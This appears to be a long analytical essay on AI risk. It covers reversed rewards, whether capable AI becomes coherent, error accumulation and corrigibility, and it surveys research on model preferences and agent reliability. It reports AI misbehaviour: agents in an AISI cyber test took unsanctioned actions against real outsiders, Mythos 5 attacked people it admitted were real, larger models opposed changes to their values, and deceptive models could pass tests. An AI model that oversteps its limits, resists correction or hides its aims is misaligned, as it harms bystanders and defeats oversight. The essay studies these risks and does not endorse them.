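To show how much a small chance of reversal could matter, he supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that successfully minimises suffering can then improve matters by at most one millionth of the maximum. An AI with the sign reversed makes them worse by nearly the whole maximum. If *p* is the probability of a reversal, trying to give an AI this goal does more harm than good when

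p × 1 > 10⁻⁶ (approximately).

The result depends on counting only suffering. If the best possible future is instead worth +1, the worst −1 and the default about 0, giving the AI the right values is worth (1 − p) − p on average, where p is the probability of a reversal. This is positive as long as p is below one half. Tomasik recognises this, and notes that when people want more of something rare, the amount of it cannot fall by much. The figure of one millionth is only an illustration, and he calls the calculation simplistic.

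He draws a similar conclusion about alignment research. The risk of a near miss is about zero with no such research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and zero with perfect research. It must peak somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak people are on. This curve leaves out every other way AI could cause suffering, and he does not claim to know where the peak is.

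Tomasik raises several doubts about whether near misses are worse overall, and he has no firm view. A paperclip maximiser might simulate suffering minds because they were useful for its work, and nothing in its values would discourage it. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. Or it might misunderstand what consciousness is and create far fewer conscious minds than a fully aligned AI would. But he thinks a sign reversal would be so bad that even a very small chance of one might make near misses worse on balance.

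A sign reversal is also one of the easier faults to guard against. Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory, sanity checks, and having independent teams specify the AI's values. If each of two teams reverses the sign once in a thousand attempts, and their mistakes are independent, both will reverse it only once in a million, and comparing their work will catch the reversals that only one team makes. That barely meets the threshold in his example, so he might want a third team. Independent teams would help less with the depressed minds, because all of them could share the same mistaken idea of happiness.

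The timing of the reversal also matters. If the reward is reversed at the start of training, the model behaves very badly while it is still weak, and someone notices in the morning, as Ziegler's team did. A reversal late in the training of a very capable system would leave much less time to notice. Labellers with the power to halt training could stop that run early, but only if the system was still writing text for them to read and had not yet learned to act on its own.

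## Whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable

A reversed reward, or any other fault in an AI's values, does the most damage if the AI pursues the resulting goal consistently. An assistant that looks for high bills on Monday and low ones on Tuesday wastes money, but its purchases don't build towards a larger goal. The worst scenarios assume a coherent agent, meaning one whose actions fit together as the pursuit of a stable set of goals. Such an agent keeps the same wrong goal through a long series of steps, such as acquiring resources, avoiding correction and removing obstacles. The theorems about strong optimisation also assume coherence, because they describe maximisers, so they don't show whether real systems become more coherent as they improve.

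### The argument from exploitation

The traditional argument that they will starts from the losses that inconsistent agents suffer. Suppose the shopping assistant prefers pears to plums, apples to pears, and plums to apples, and will pay 10 cents to swap a box of fruit for one it prefers. A trader who knows this can exploit it:

1. The assistant has plums and pays 10 cents to swap them for pears.
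2. It pays 10 cents to swap the pears for apples.
3. It pays 10 cents to swap the apples for plums.

The assistant now has the plums it started with and 30 cents less. After a thousand rounds, it will have lost €300. This is called a money pump, and it works only because the assistant's preferences are circular.

Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would protect their goals and repair their own irrationality. An agent that noticed it was losing resources for no benefit would have a reason to change whatever was causing the loss. In 2007 he claimed to show that an agent without such weaknesses must maximise expected utility. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a later statement of the same idea, argues that any agent that departs from expected-utility maximisation can end up worse off by its own standards. If capable agents avoid such losses, they will come to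 act like expected-utility maximisers.

Writers on AI risk often say that "coherence theorems" prove that AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems they usually cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, contains nothing about what an agent stands to lose by violating its conditions.

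"Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. For example, an agent that gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying €1 if it rains and the other €1 if it doesn't. It spends €1.20 and always gets back €1. This guaranteed loss is a reason to have consistent probabilities, whatever the agent wants.

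The complete class theorem comes closer. It states that a policy maximises expected utility, for some set of probabilities all above zero, exactly when no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes that the agent can rank the results of its actions, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

Thornley focuses on agents that can't rank everything. Suppose the assistant has no preference between a tasty basket and a healthy one. If it is exactly indifferent, adding a free lemon to either basket would make it prefer that basket. But it might instead have a gap in its preferences because taste and health are too hard to compare, and then it would still have no preference after the lemon was added. An agent with such gaps isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because a utility function gives every option a number and any two numbers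 can be compared.

These gaps can also expose the assistant to a money pump. The assistant starts with the tasty basket, which includes a dessert. A trader offers the healthy basket in exchange, and the assistant, having no preference between the two, might accept. The trader then offers the tasty basket without its dessert, and the assistant might accept again, losing the dessert and getting nothing in return.

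Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After the assistant gives up the tasty basket with dessert, it refuses the same basket without dessert. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred that basket to the healthy one. Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

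Under this policy, once the assistant has turned down the complete tasty basket, it acts as if it ranked the healthy basket above the incomplete one. Its choices look a little more like a maximiser's after each trade, although its preferences still have gaps.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the argument. As Riley Harris summarises it, predicting AI behaviour this way requires three claims, all of which Bales disputes:

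- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- People can predict how an expected-utility maximiser will behave.

Thornley's policy is a reason to doubt the second claim. The first is doubtful because an inconsistent agent loses money only if someone offers it the right trades, and finding every inconsistency might cost more money than it saves. The third claim fails without some assumption about what the agent wants, because an assistant that swaps fruit all day could be maximising a utility function that counts swaps.

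A weaker version of the argument survives these replies. Some of Thornley's critics always took "coherence theorem" to mean a family of results rather than one result that covers every agent. Each result shows that an agent that avoids a particular kind of loss is consistent in a particular way. An agent that keeps undoing its own work will also achieve less, so developers will try to train that out of it. This is some reason to expect capable systems to become more consistent, but it doesn't show that they will end up with a single goal, or how consistent a system has to be before a wrong goal becomes dangerous.

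### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that coherence falls as intelligence rises. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence, because people are the smartest creatures yet pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He thought fears of a misaligned superintelligence depended on it being "supercoherent", meaning far more coherent than any person or institution.

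To test the theory, he recruited 14 people who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 well-known people, other organisms, organisations and machine-learning models. Five ranked everything on the lists by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which the instructions defined as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for the entity's behaviour. No one did both rankings or knew the hypothesis.

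In every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Machine-learning models also seemed much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and its main weakness is that the six people who judged coherence disagreed widely. He also noted that observers may judge an action incoherent when they don't understand the reason for it, and a crow's goals are harder to guess than a sea anemone's. Something can also have many goals without pursuing them badly. A company with a hundred products is harder to describe with one simple goal than a thermostat is, but it may coordinate its work very well. The survey is therefore better evidence about how people see intelligent things than about how those things behave.

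### Bias and variance in models' errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to replace these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Incoherence, in this technical sense, is variance divided by error. Suppose three assistants estimate a grocery bill, and each is wrong by exactly €4 every time. All three have an average squared error of 16, but they differ in how much of it comes from bias and how much from variance.

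| Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always €4 too high | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| €4 too high in three runs out of four, otherwise €4 too low | 4 | 12 | 75% |
| €4 too high or too low equally often | 0 | 16 | 100% |

An assistant that overestimates three times out of four has an obvious tendency, but this measure still classes most of its error as incoherent.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence. The model gives each option a probability, and its error grows as the probability of the right option falls. The model's typical answer is the geometric mean of these probabilities across runs, rescaled to add up to 1. Bias is the KL divergence between the right answer and the typical one, and variance is the average KL divergence between the typical answer and each run. For example, if a question has two options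 and the model gives the right one a probability of 80% in one run and 20% in another, its typical answer gives each option 50%. The bias is then 1 bit, the variance is 0.32 bits, and the incoherence is 24%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models. The tasks included answering difficult science questions (GPQA), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU), fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answering questions about the model's attitude to matters such as survival or having its objectives changed.

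In all these tests, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how hard the task was. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

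In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They interpret this as evidence that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

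Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as expected, since averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. If the assistant that overestimates three times out of four averages twelve estimates, its variance falls from 12 to 1 while its squared bias stays at 4, so its incoherence falls from 75% to 20%. Tests of o4-mini on the science questions, averaging up to 32 answers, confirmed this pattern. A larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

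### What the measurements leave open

In a blog post about the results, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The conclusion drew strong criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". Their measure of incoherence covers only a model's errors, so it can't show how consistently the model pursues a goal when it succeeds. An assistant that gets one order in a million wrong, in a different way each time, scores 100% for incoherence, while a program that gives the same answer to every question scores zero.

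The researchers accepted that the word had misled readers. They renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and revised the blog post to explain that it describes the make-up of a model's errors, regardless of how many there are. But they still argued that people would be safer if a model's few remaining errors were random, because a wrong goal that varied between runs would be harder to pursue over time.

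That reply would be more convincing if the experiments had measured goals. A small model that keeps missing the lowest point of a bowl has a large bias because it lacks skill, not because it is aiming for some other point. Larger models reduce this kind of bias as they learn. People worry about a model that has the skill to reach the right point but has the wrong one as its goal, and such a model might not improve in the same way.

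Deception would be particularly hard to detect with such tests. If a deceptive model behaved well in every test and sought power only when it expected to succeed, its measured bias would be close to zero. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive model would show up as biased, since it would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. This is true of its behaviour as a whole, but the tests would cover only the part where it behaved well.

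The finding about reasoning length is the most robust, though its cause is uncertain. Comparing runs on the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation. But a critic suggested that a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question, and the result would reveal little about the model. The correlation may be enough to predict what errors on long tasks will look like, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if developers changed how models reason.

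The evidence about model size is weaker. Critics pointed out that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. The researchers replied that it rose in two of the three settings they had emphasised, but those were the survey of people's opinions and the experiment with the bowl. The blog post now calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, which fits the results better than a general rise or fall.

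Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces text or actions one step at a time, and almost none of the possible step-by-step processes optimise for a fixed goal. Critics replied that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. The researchers agreed, but said their point was that every such property takes work to achieve. Developers are working to make agents complete long tasks, but they select for fewer errors and have no particular reason to care whether the remaining errors come from bias or variance.

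Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. As capability increases, they expect variance and the model's own departures to shrink, leaving the mistakes in the objective. They believe their tasks contained no serious mistakes of this kind. The most important qualification to the paper's results is therefore that they don't count against the danger of a capable agent maximising a flawed proxy. The researchers themselves recommend giving relatively more attention to reward hacking.

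### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to the ordinary meaning of coherence by testing whether models' stated preferences fit together. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

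P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility one unit higher than *y*, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better the formula predicts choices, the more consistent the preferences.

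The fit improved as models became larger. Circular preferences also became less common. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes had circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

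These results support the idea that coherence grows with capability, but they are still compatible with many money pumps. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so if just under 1% of those triples were cyclic, there would be about 200,000 circular preferences.

Some of the preferences were also disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, which resembles the goal preservation Omohundro predicted. Mazeika and colleagues note that this finding doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes.

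In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so they tested whether the preferences carried over to new cases. For each of 100 statements from the earlier study, they wrote a "ladder" of seven versions, each more desirable than the last. A ladder about free speech might run from a ban on all criticism of the government to complete freedom to criticise it. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it chose better versions at least as often as worse ones.

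On average, models passed 59.5% of these comparisons. When they directly compared two versions on the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't mean they misunderstood the order. The table shows pass rates for models tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
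| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Size didn't have a consistent effect, since Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more consistent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

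The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, a model would pass only about 60% of the time. The results are so far compatible with preferences that mostly run in the right direction, and other statistics in the paper confirm that the preferences do. Models can become better at ranking very different outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues found, without becoming reliable at ranking similar ones.

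A more serious challenge is that consistent answers may have little influence on what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the earlier finding in seven models, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

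Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since judges preferred what they produced 76.8% of the time when the researchers added a plea for effort. Outcomes also had some effect, because work done for an obviously harmful cause won only 40.5% of its comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

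This is good evidence that a model's choices in a questionnaire don't reveal what motivates it, but it doesn't show that the preferences never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations. A shopping assistant could work equally carefully for every customer and still steer them all towards the shops it favoured.

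Small changes in wording can also reverse a model's choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on the same conflict between individual and group interests, worded in two logically equivalent ways. Models chose one of the options in 4.3% of responses with one wording and 68.8% with the other. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of their choices, but that adding a clearly inferior option often changed the odds of their choosing one original option over another.

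These inconsistencies matter for assistants that act on someone else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that turn a person's description of their tastes into judgements about priced offers. If a family values a cheese at €6 and a ham at €5, an assistant should prefer the cheese at €4 to the ham at €4. The models' judgements about items and offers didn't fit any single set of values like these, so the assistant might choose differently depending on how it framed the question.

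### What incoherent failures would do

Inconsistency makes some catastrophes less likely, but it can also make accidents more frequent. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps, and an AI that wants to take over has a 10% chance of doing something irrelevant at each one. If a single lapse ruins the plan, the takeover has a 12% chance of succeeding. That chance would be higher if the AI noticed its lapses and tried again, as a capable agent might. If the same AI runs a power grid where any lapse could cause a blackout, it has an 88% chance of at least one lapse in 20 steps.

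The blog post by Hägele and colleagues gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Such an AI wouldn't then disable the emergency services, as one that wanted a meltdown might. That limits the damage, but the meltdown itself could be just as bad. How often such accidents happen and whether the errors accumulate depend on the safeguards around the system.

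An AI doesn't need to be supercoherent to be dangerous. Governments often work against themselves, yet they can still win wars. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has 30. If capability grows faster than coherence falls, disorganised AIs could become more dangerous with each generation.

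Sohl-Dickstein also argues that incoherence is less likely to surprise people because it would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with subtly wrong goals might seem cooperative until it turned on them. This is plausible for frequent errors, which testers will see, but less so for errors that occur once in a million runs or only when a prompt is worded unusually.

For the same reason, inconsistency can undermine an AI with good values. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent only if its choices in one situation help predict its choices in another. An assistant might refuse in every test to spend more than €200, then spend €2,000 because a customer phrased the request differently. Greater coherence would make that assistant safer, but it would make an assistant with a harmful goal more dangerous.

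Random errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones when there is time to compare answers. The shopping assistant could draft an order ten times and place the most common version, which would usually prevent an accidental order for forty kilos of rice. This wouldn't help if the assistant misread the price in every draft. An agent controlling a reactor could also compare drafts of a decision before acting, but it couldn't undo a decision it had already carried out.

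## Whether remaining errors are corrected or add up to catastrophe

An agent that can't undo its decisions must never make a disastrous one. Whether it manages this depends on how often it fails, how many decisions it makes, and whether people can repair its failures before they do lasting harm.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose every action has the same chance *p* of failing, and no failure makes another more or less likely. All *n* actions succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

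1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p* is one in a million, this chance grows as follows:

| Actions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

A shopping service that handled ten million orders a day would reach a million orders in about two and a half hours. To keep the risk of a failure below 1% over a billion orders, it would need a failure rate below one in 100 billion orders.

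Copies of the same model don't fail independently, though. Suppose the service runs 1,000 copies that always receive the same price list and so make the same mistake at the same moment. A million orders then contain only 1,000 separate chances to fail, and the chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%. But each failure now affects 1,000 families, so the average number of bad orders is still one. This is an improvement if a single bad order would be a disaster, but worse if people could cope with one bad order and not with a thousand.

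Shared faults also weaken safeguards. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous order in 100, all three will miss the same order only once in a million. But if a common fault disables all three once in 1,000 orders, they will fail together about that often, and adding a fourth check with the same fault won't help. Overlapping training data weakens a group of diverse agents as a safeguard for the same reason. A common fault can even affect competing companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Irregular's misconfigured test environments gave both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models access to the public internet.

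Catastrophe is less likely when people can repair failures. If they catch and repair 99.9% of failures in time, a failure rate of one in a million becomes a catastrophe rate of one in a billion, and the risk over a million actions falls to 0.1%. OpenAI made this kind of repair when it quickly withdrew its sycophantic update. But the risk depends on the share of the *worst* failures that people catch, and a high overall catch rate can hide serious misses. A reviewer who misses an emptied bank account can still have an excellent average if they notice every unwanted bag of lentils.

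The risks also rise as systems improve. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable systems are more likely to work against their developers undetected, partly because more of their reasoning may be hidden. People will use them more, give them wider permissions and check less of their work. The systems would also be better at escaping control or gaining power if they tried.

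Redwood Research roughly guesses that, at a company that takes no special precautions, a system that makes AI research three times as fast would carry a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for a system that can just about automate the research entirely. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, but they illustrate how the chance of catastrophe could rise while ordinary errors become rarer.

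### Whether any fixed error rate ends in disaster

Roman Yampolskiy, who helped propose artificial stupidity, argues that no error rate above zero is good enough for a superintelligence, because a system that keeps making decisions will eventually make one that causes a disaster. If every decision has the same independent, nonzero chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one over *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which does go to zero as *n* grows without limit. The argument is weaker than it looks because these assumptions may not hold.

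One assumption is that the yearly risk stays fixed. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe by a given time if that risk starts at 1% and then changes in different ways.

| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
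| Doubles every year, up to 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the risk of disaster is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the system runs. People therefore don't have to eliminate errors, as long as they keep reducing the risk quickly enough. Dividing the first year's risk by the number of the year, so that it is 0.5% in year two and 0.33% in year three, reduces it slightly too slowly. Disaster is then still certain eventually, though it could take longer than anyone has reason to plan for.

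The argument also treats the error rate as a known property of the system. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. The average rate is one disaster in a million actions, but the chance of disaster never exceeds 10%, however many actions the system takes. Each year without a disaster also makes it less likely that the flaw exists.

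Even if a constant risk eventually leads to disaster, that can take a very long time. At a risk of one in a billion a year, it takes almost 700 million years for the chance of disaster to reach 50%. Some industries already accept a risk above zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate, the chance of such an error in 100 million flight hours is about 10%. Regulators can accept this risk because after a crash, however terrible, other aircraft can keep flying and investigators can look for the cause.

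Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strongest when a failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. Another problem is that nobody can measure a very low failure rate directly. In *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, the AI researcher David Krueger gives the example of a robot that has learned people's values well enough to fold towels, but has a one-in-100-million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. The robot has a 73% chance of getting through a year of tests without deciding to take over, but on average it will do so after about three years. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 of them, on average one will do so within 28 hours.

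If a towel-folding robot decided to take over the world, people could unplug it before it succeeded. The same decision would be more worrying in a system with real power. Krueger is also concerned that a way of learning values that works nearly all the time could lead developers to deploy more dangerous systems than they otherwise would. Without a good-enough method, they might avoid such tasks or build less capable machines from separate, simpler parts.

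### How reliable current agents are

Tests of current agents find many ordinary failures but are far from able to rule out rare ones. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after dropping 24 others that contained errors.

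Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tried rewording the instructions, changing data formats and making tools fail with 20% probability. To measure consistency, they calculated (2s − 1)² for each task, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

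Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the GAIA benchmark. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when given the same request in different words. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

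The results on harm were more encouraging. Recent models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity),

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a severe one. By this measure, an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks is exactly as safe as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Both score 0.99. The researchers recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report how severe violations are as a separate figure.

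The samples are also too small to find such disasters. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and finding no severe violations in them would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 2.3%. This matters because, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of agents' failures is heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. The paper recommends evaluating everything an agent does during a task and how well the system recovers when something goes wrong.

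In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that evaluates new models, found more serious failures in one of its own tests. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
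|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could finish the task only by exceeding its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to finish the task properly.

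The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents used. Applying the formula for independent failures to the 10 runs out of 122 therefore wouldn't give a valid forecast. Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity evaluations found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, a rate about 1,900 times lower. But the two counts cover different behaviour under different conditions, and neither is a general error rate for AI agents.

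*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results, which is another reason to doubt that different companies' systems would fail independently.

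### When correction outpaces new errors

Whether failures accumulate depends on what people can do once they have found them. As an illustration, let e(k) be the size of a system's error after *k* rounds of development, and suppose that

e(k + 1) = c·e(k) + d.

Here *c* is the factor by which each round of correction multiplies the existing error, and *d* is the new error each round introduces. If *c* is above 1, the existing error grows.

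| Round | c = 0.5, d = 0.01 | c = 1.1, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| 49 | 0.020 | 1.067 |

With *c* at 0.5, the error settles at d/(1 − c), or 0.02, whatever its starting value. It never reaches zero because each round eventually adds as much error as it removes. With *c* at 1.1, an error that starts ten times smaller passes 1 within 50 rounds, even with no new mistakes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *c* or *d* for a real system.

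Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that corrigible systems fit the first column. He used "corrigible" broadly, for systems that help people notice mistakes, keep them informed and leave them in control. He claimed that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible over time, so that imperfect designs within a "basin of attraction" around an acceptable one would tend to move towards it.

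His main reason, which *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes, is that a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if its own version of those preferences is inaccurate. For example, suppose an assistant wrongly believes that a family loves lentils, but knows that the family wants such errors corrected. It will pass on the family's complaints to the next version instead of its mistaken belief.

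This contradicts Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will protect their goals. Christiano replied that an agent that acts on what its overseer wants now is an exception, because what the overseer wants includes whether the agent should resist changes. He contrasted it with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values. If the agent's values are slightly wrong, it and the people become opponents, and it no longer has a reason to accept correction.

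Christiano didn't think an agent would need a very accurate picture of its overseer. An agent can easily predict that people want an off switch to work and don't want to be lied to, and a more capable agent should predict this better. But an agent can predict what people want without acting on it. Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm real people, and it often attacked anyway. Christiano's argument depends on the agent already caring, at least roughly, about what the overseer wants.

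*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that the basin is only an abstract description of ordinary engineering. Engineers test a design, work out what is wrong and fix it, and they need corrigibility because an agent without it has reasons to interfere with this process. If this is right, corrigibility lets engineers reduce errors, but they still have to find and understand each fault. That is especially hard for faults in motivation, because no instrument measures why an agent did something.

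Critics also doubt that the basin is broad in every direction. A system can change in millions of ways, and the argument seems to require that it recover from errors in all of them. Defenders reply that training probably changes a system in relatively few directions, so only those matter. This reply is plausible for small adjustments to an existing model, but less so when developers switch to a new architecture or training method.

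A large change could take a system out of the basin. Suppose that *c* is 0.5 while the error is below 0.1 but rises to 1.1 above that, because a system that far from corrigible starts to resist correction. If the error had settled at 0.02, a new architecture that added 0.09 would bring it to 0.11, and it would then keep growing. Similarly, engineers can repair almost any fault in a space probe by sending it new software by radio, unless an earlier update has stopped the probe from receiving signals.

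Christiano accepted that his argument fails if a system jumps to a completely different kind of design. He also accepted that an agent that has learned to be corrigible might behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility alone would not protect against this. Yudkowsky worried that a principle that looks safe in a weak system could have extreme results once a much more intelligent system reconsiders it. Christiano doubted this because he expected corrigibility to shape how an agent reasons rather than be a rule it reasons about. Neither had evidence from systems that intelligent.

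### A guarantee for agents that accept correction

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee corrigibility mathematically. In the basic version of his model, an assistant has three choices: it can act at once and disable its off switch, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or switch itself off. It can also send the person a message. It then receives five scores:

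- Deference is 1 if it waits and −1 otherwise.
- Switch access is 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and negative if that likelihood changes.
- Truthfulness is 1 if everything it tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
- Caution is 0 if it leaves other options as they were, and falls towards −1 the more it changes them.
- Usefulness measures how well the task goes, on a scale from −B to B.

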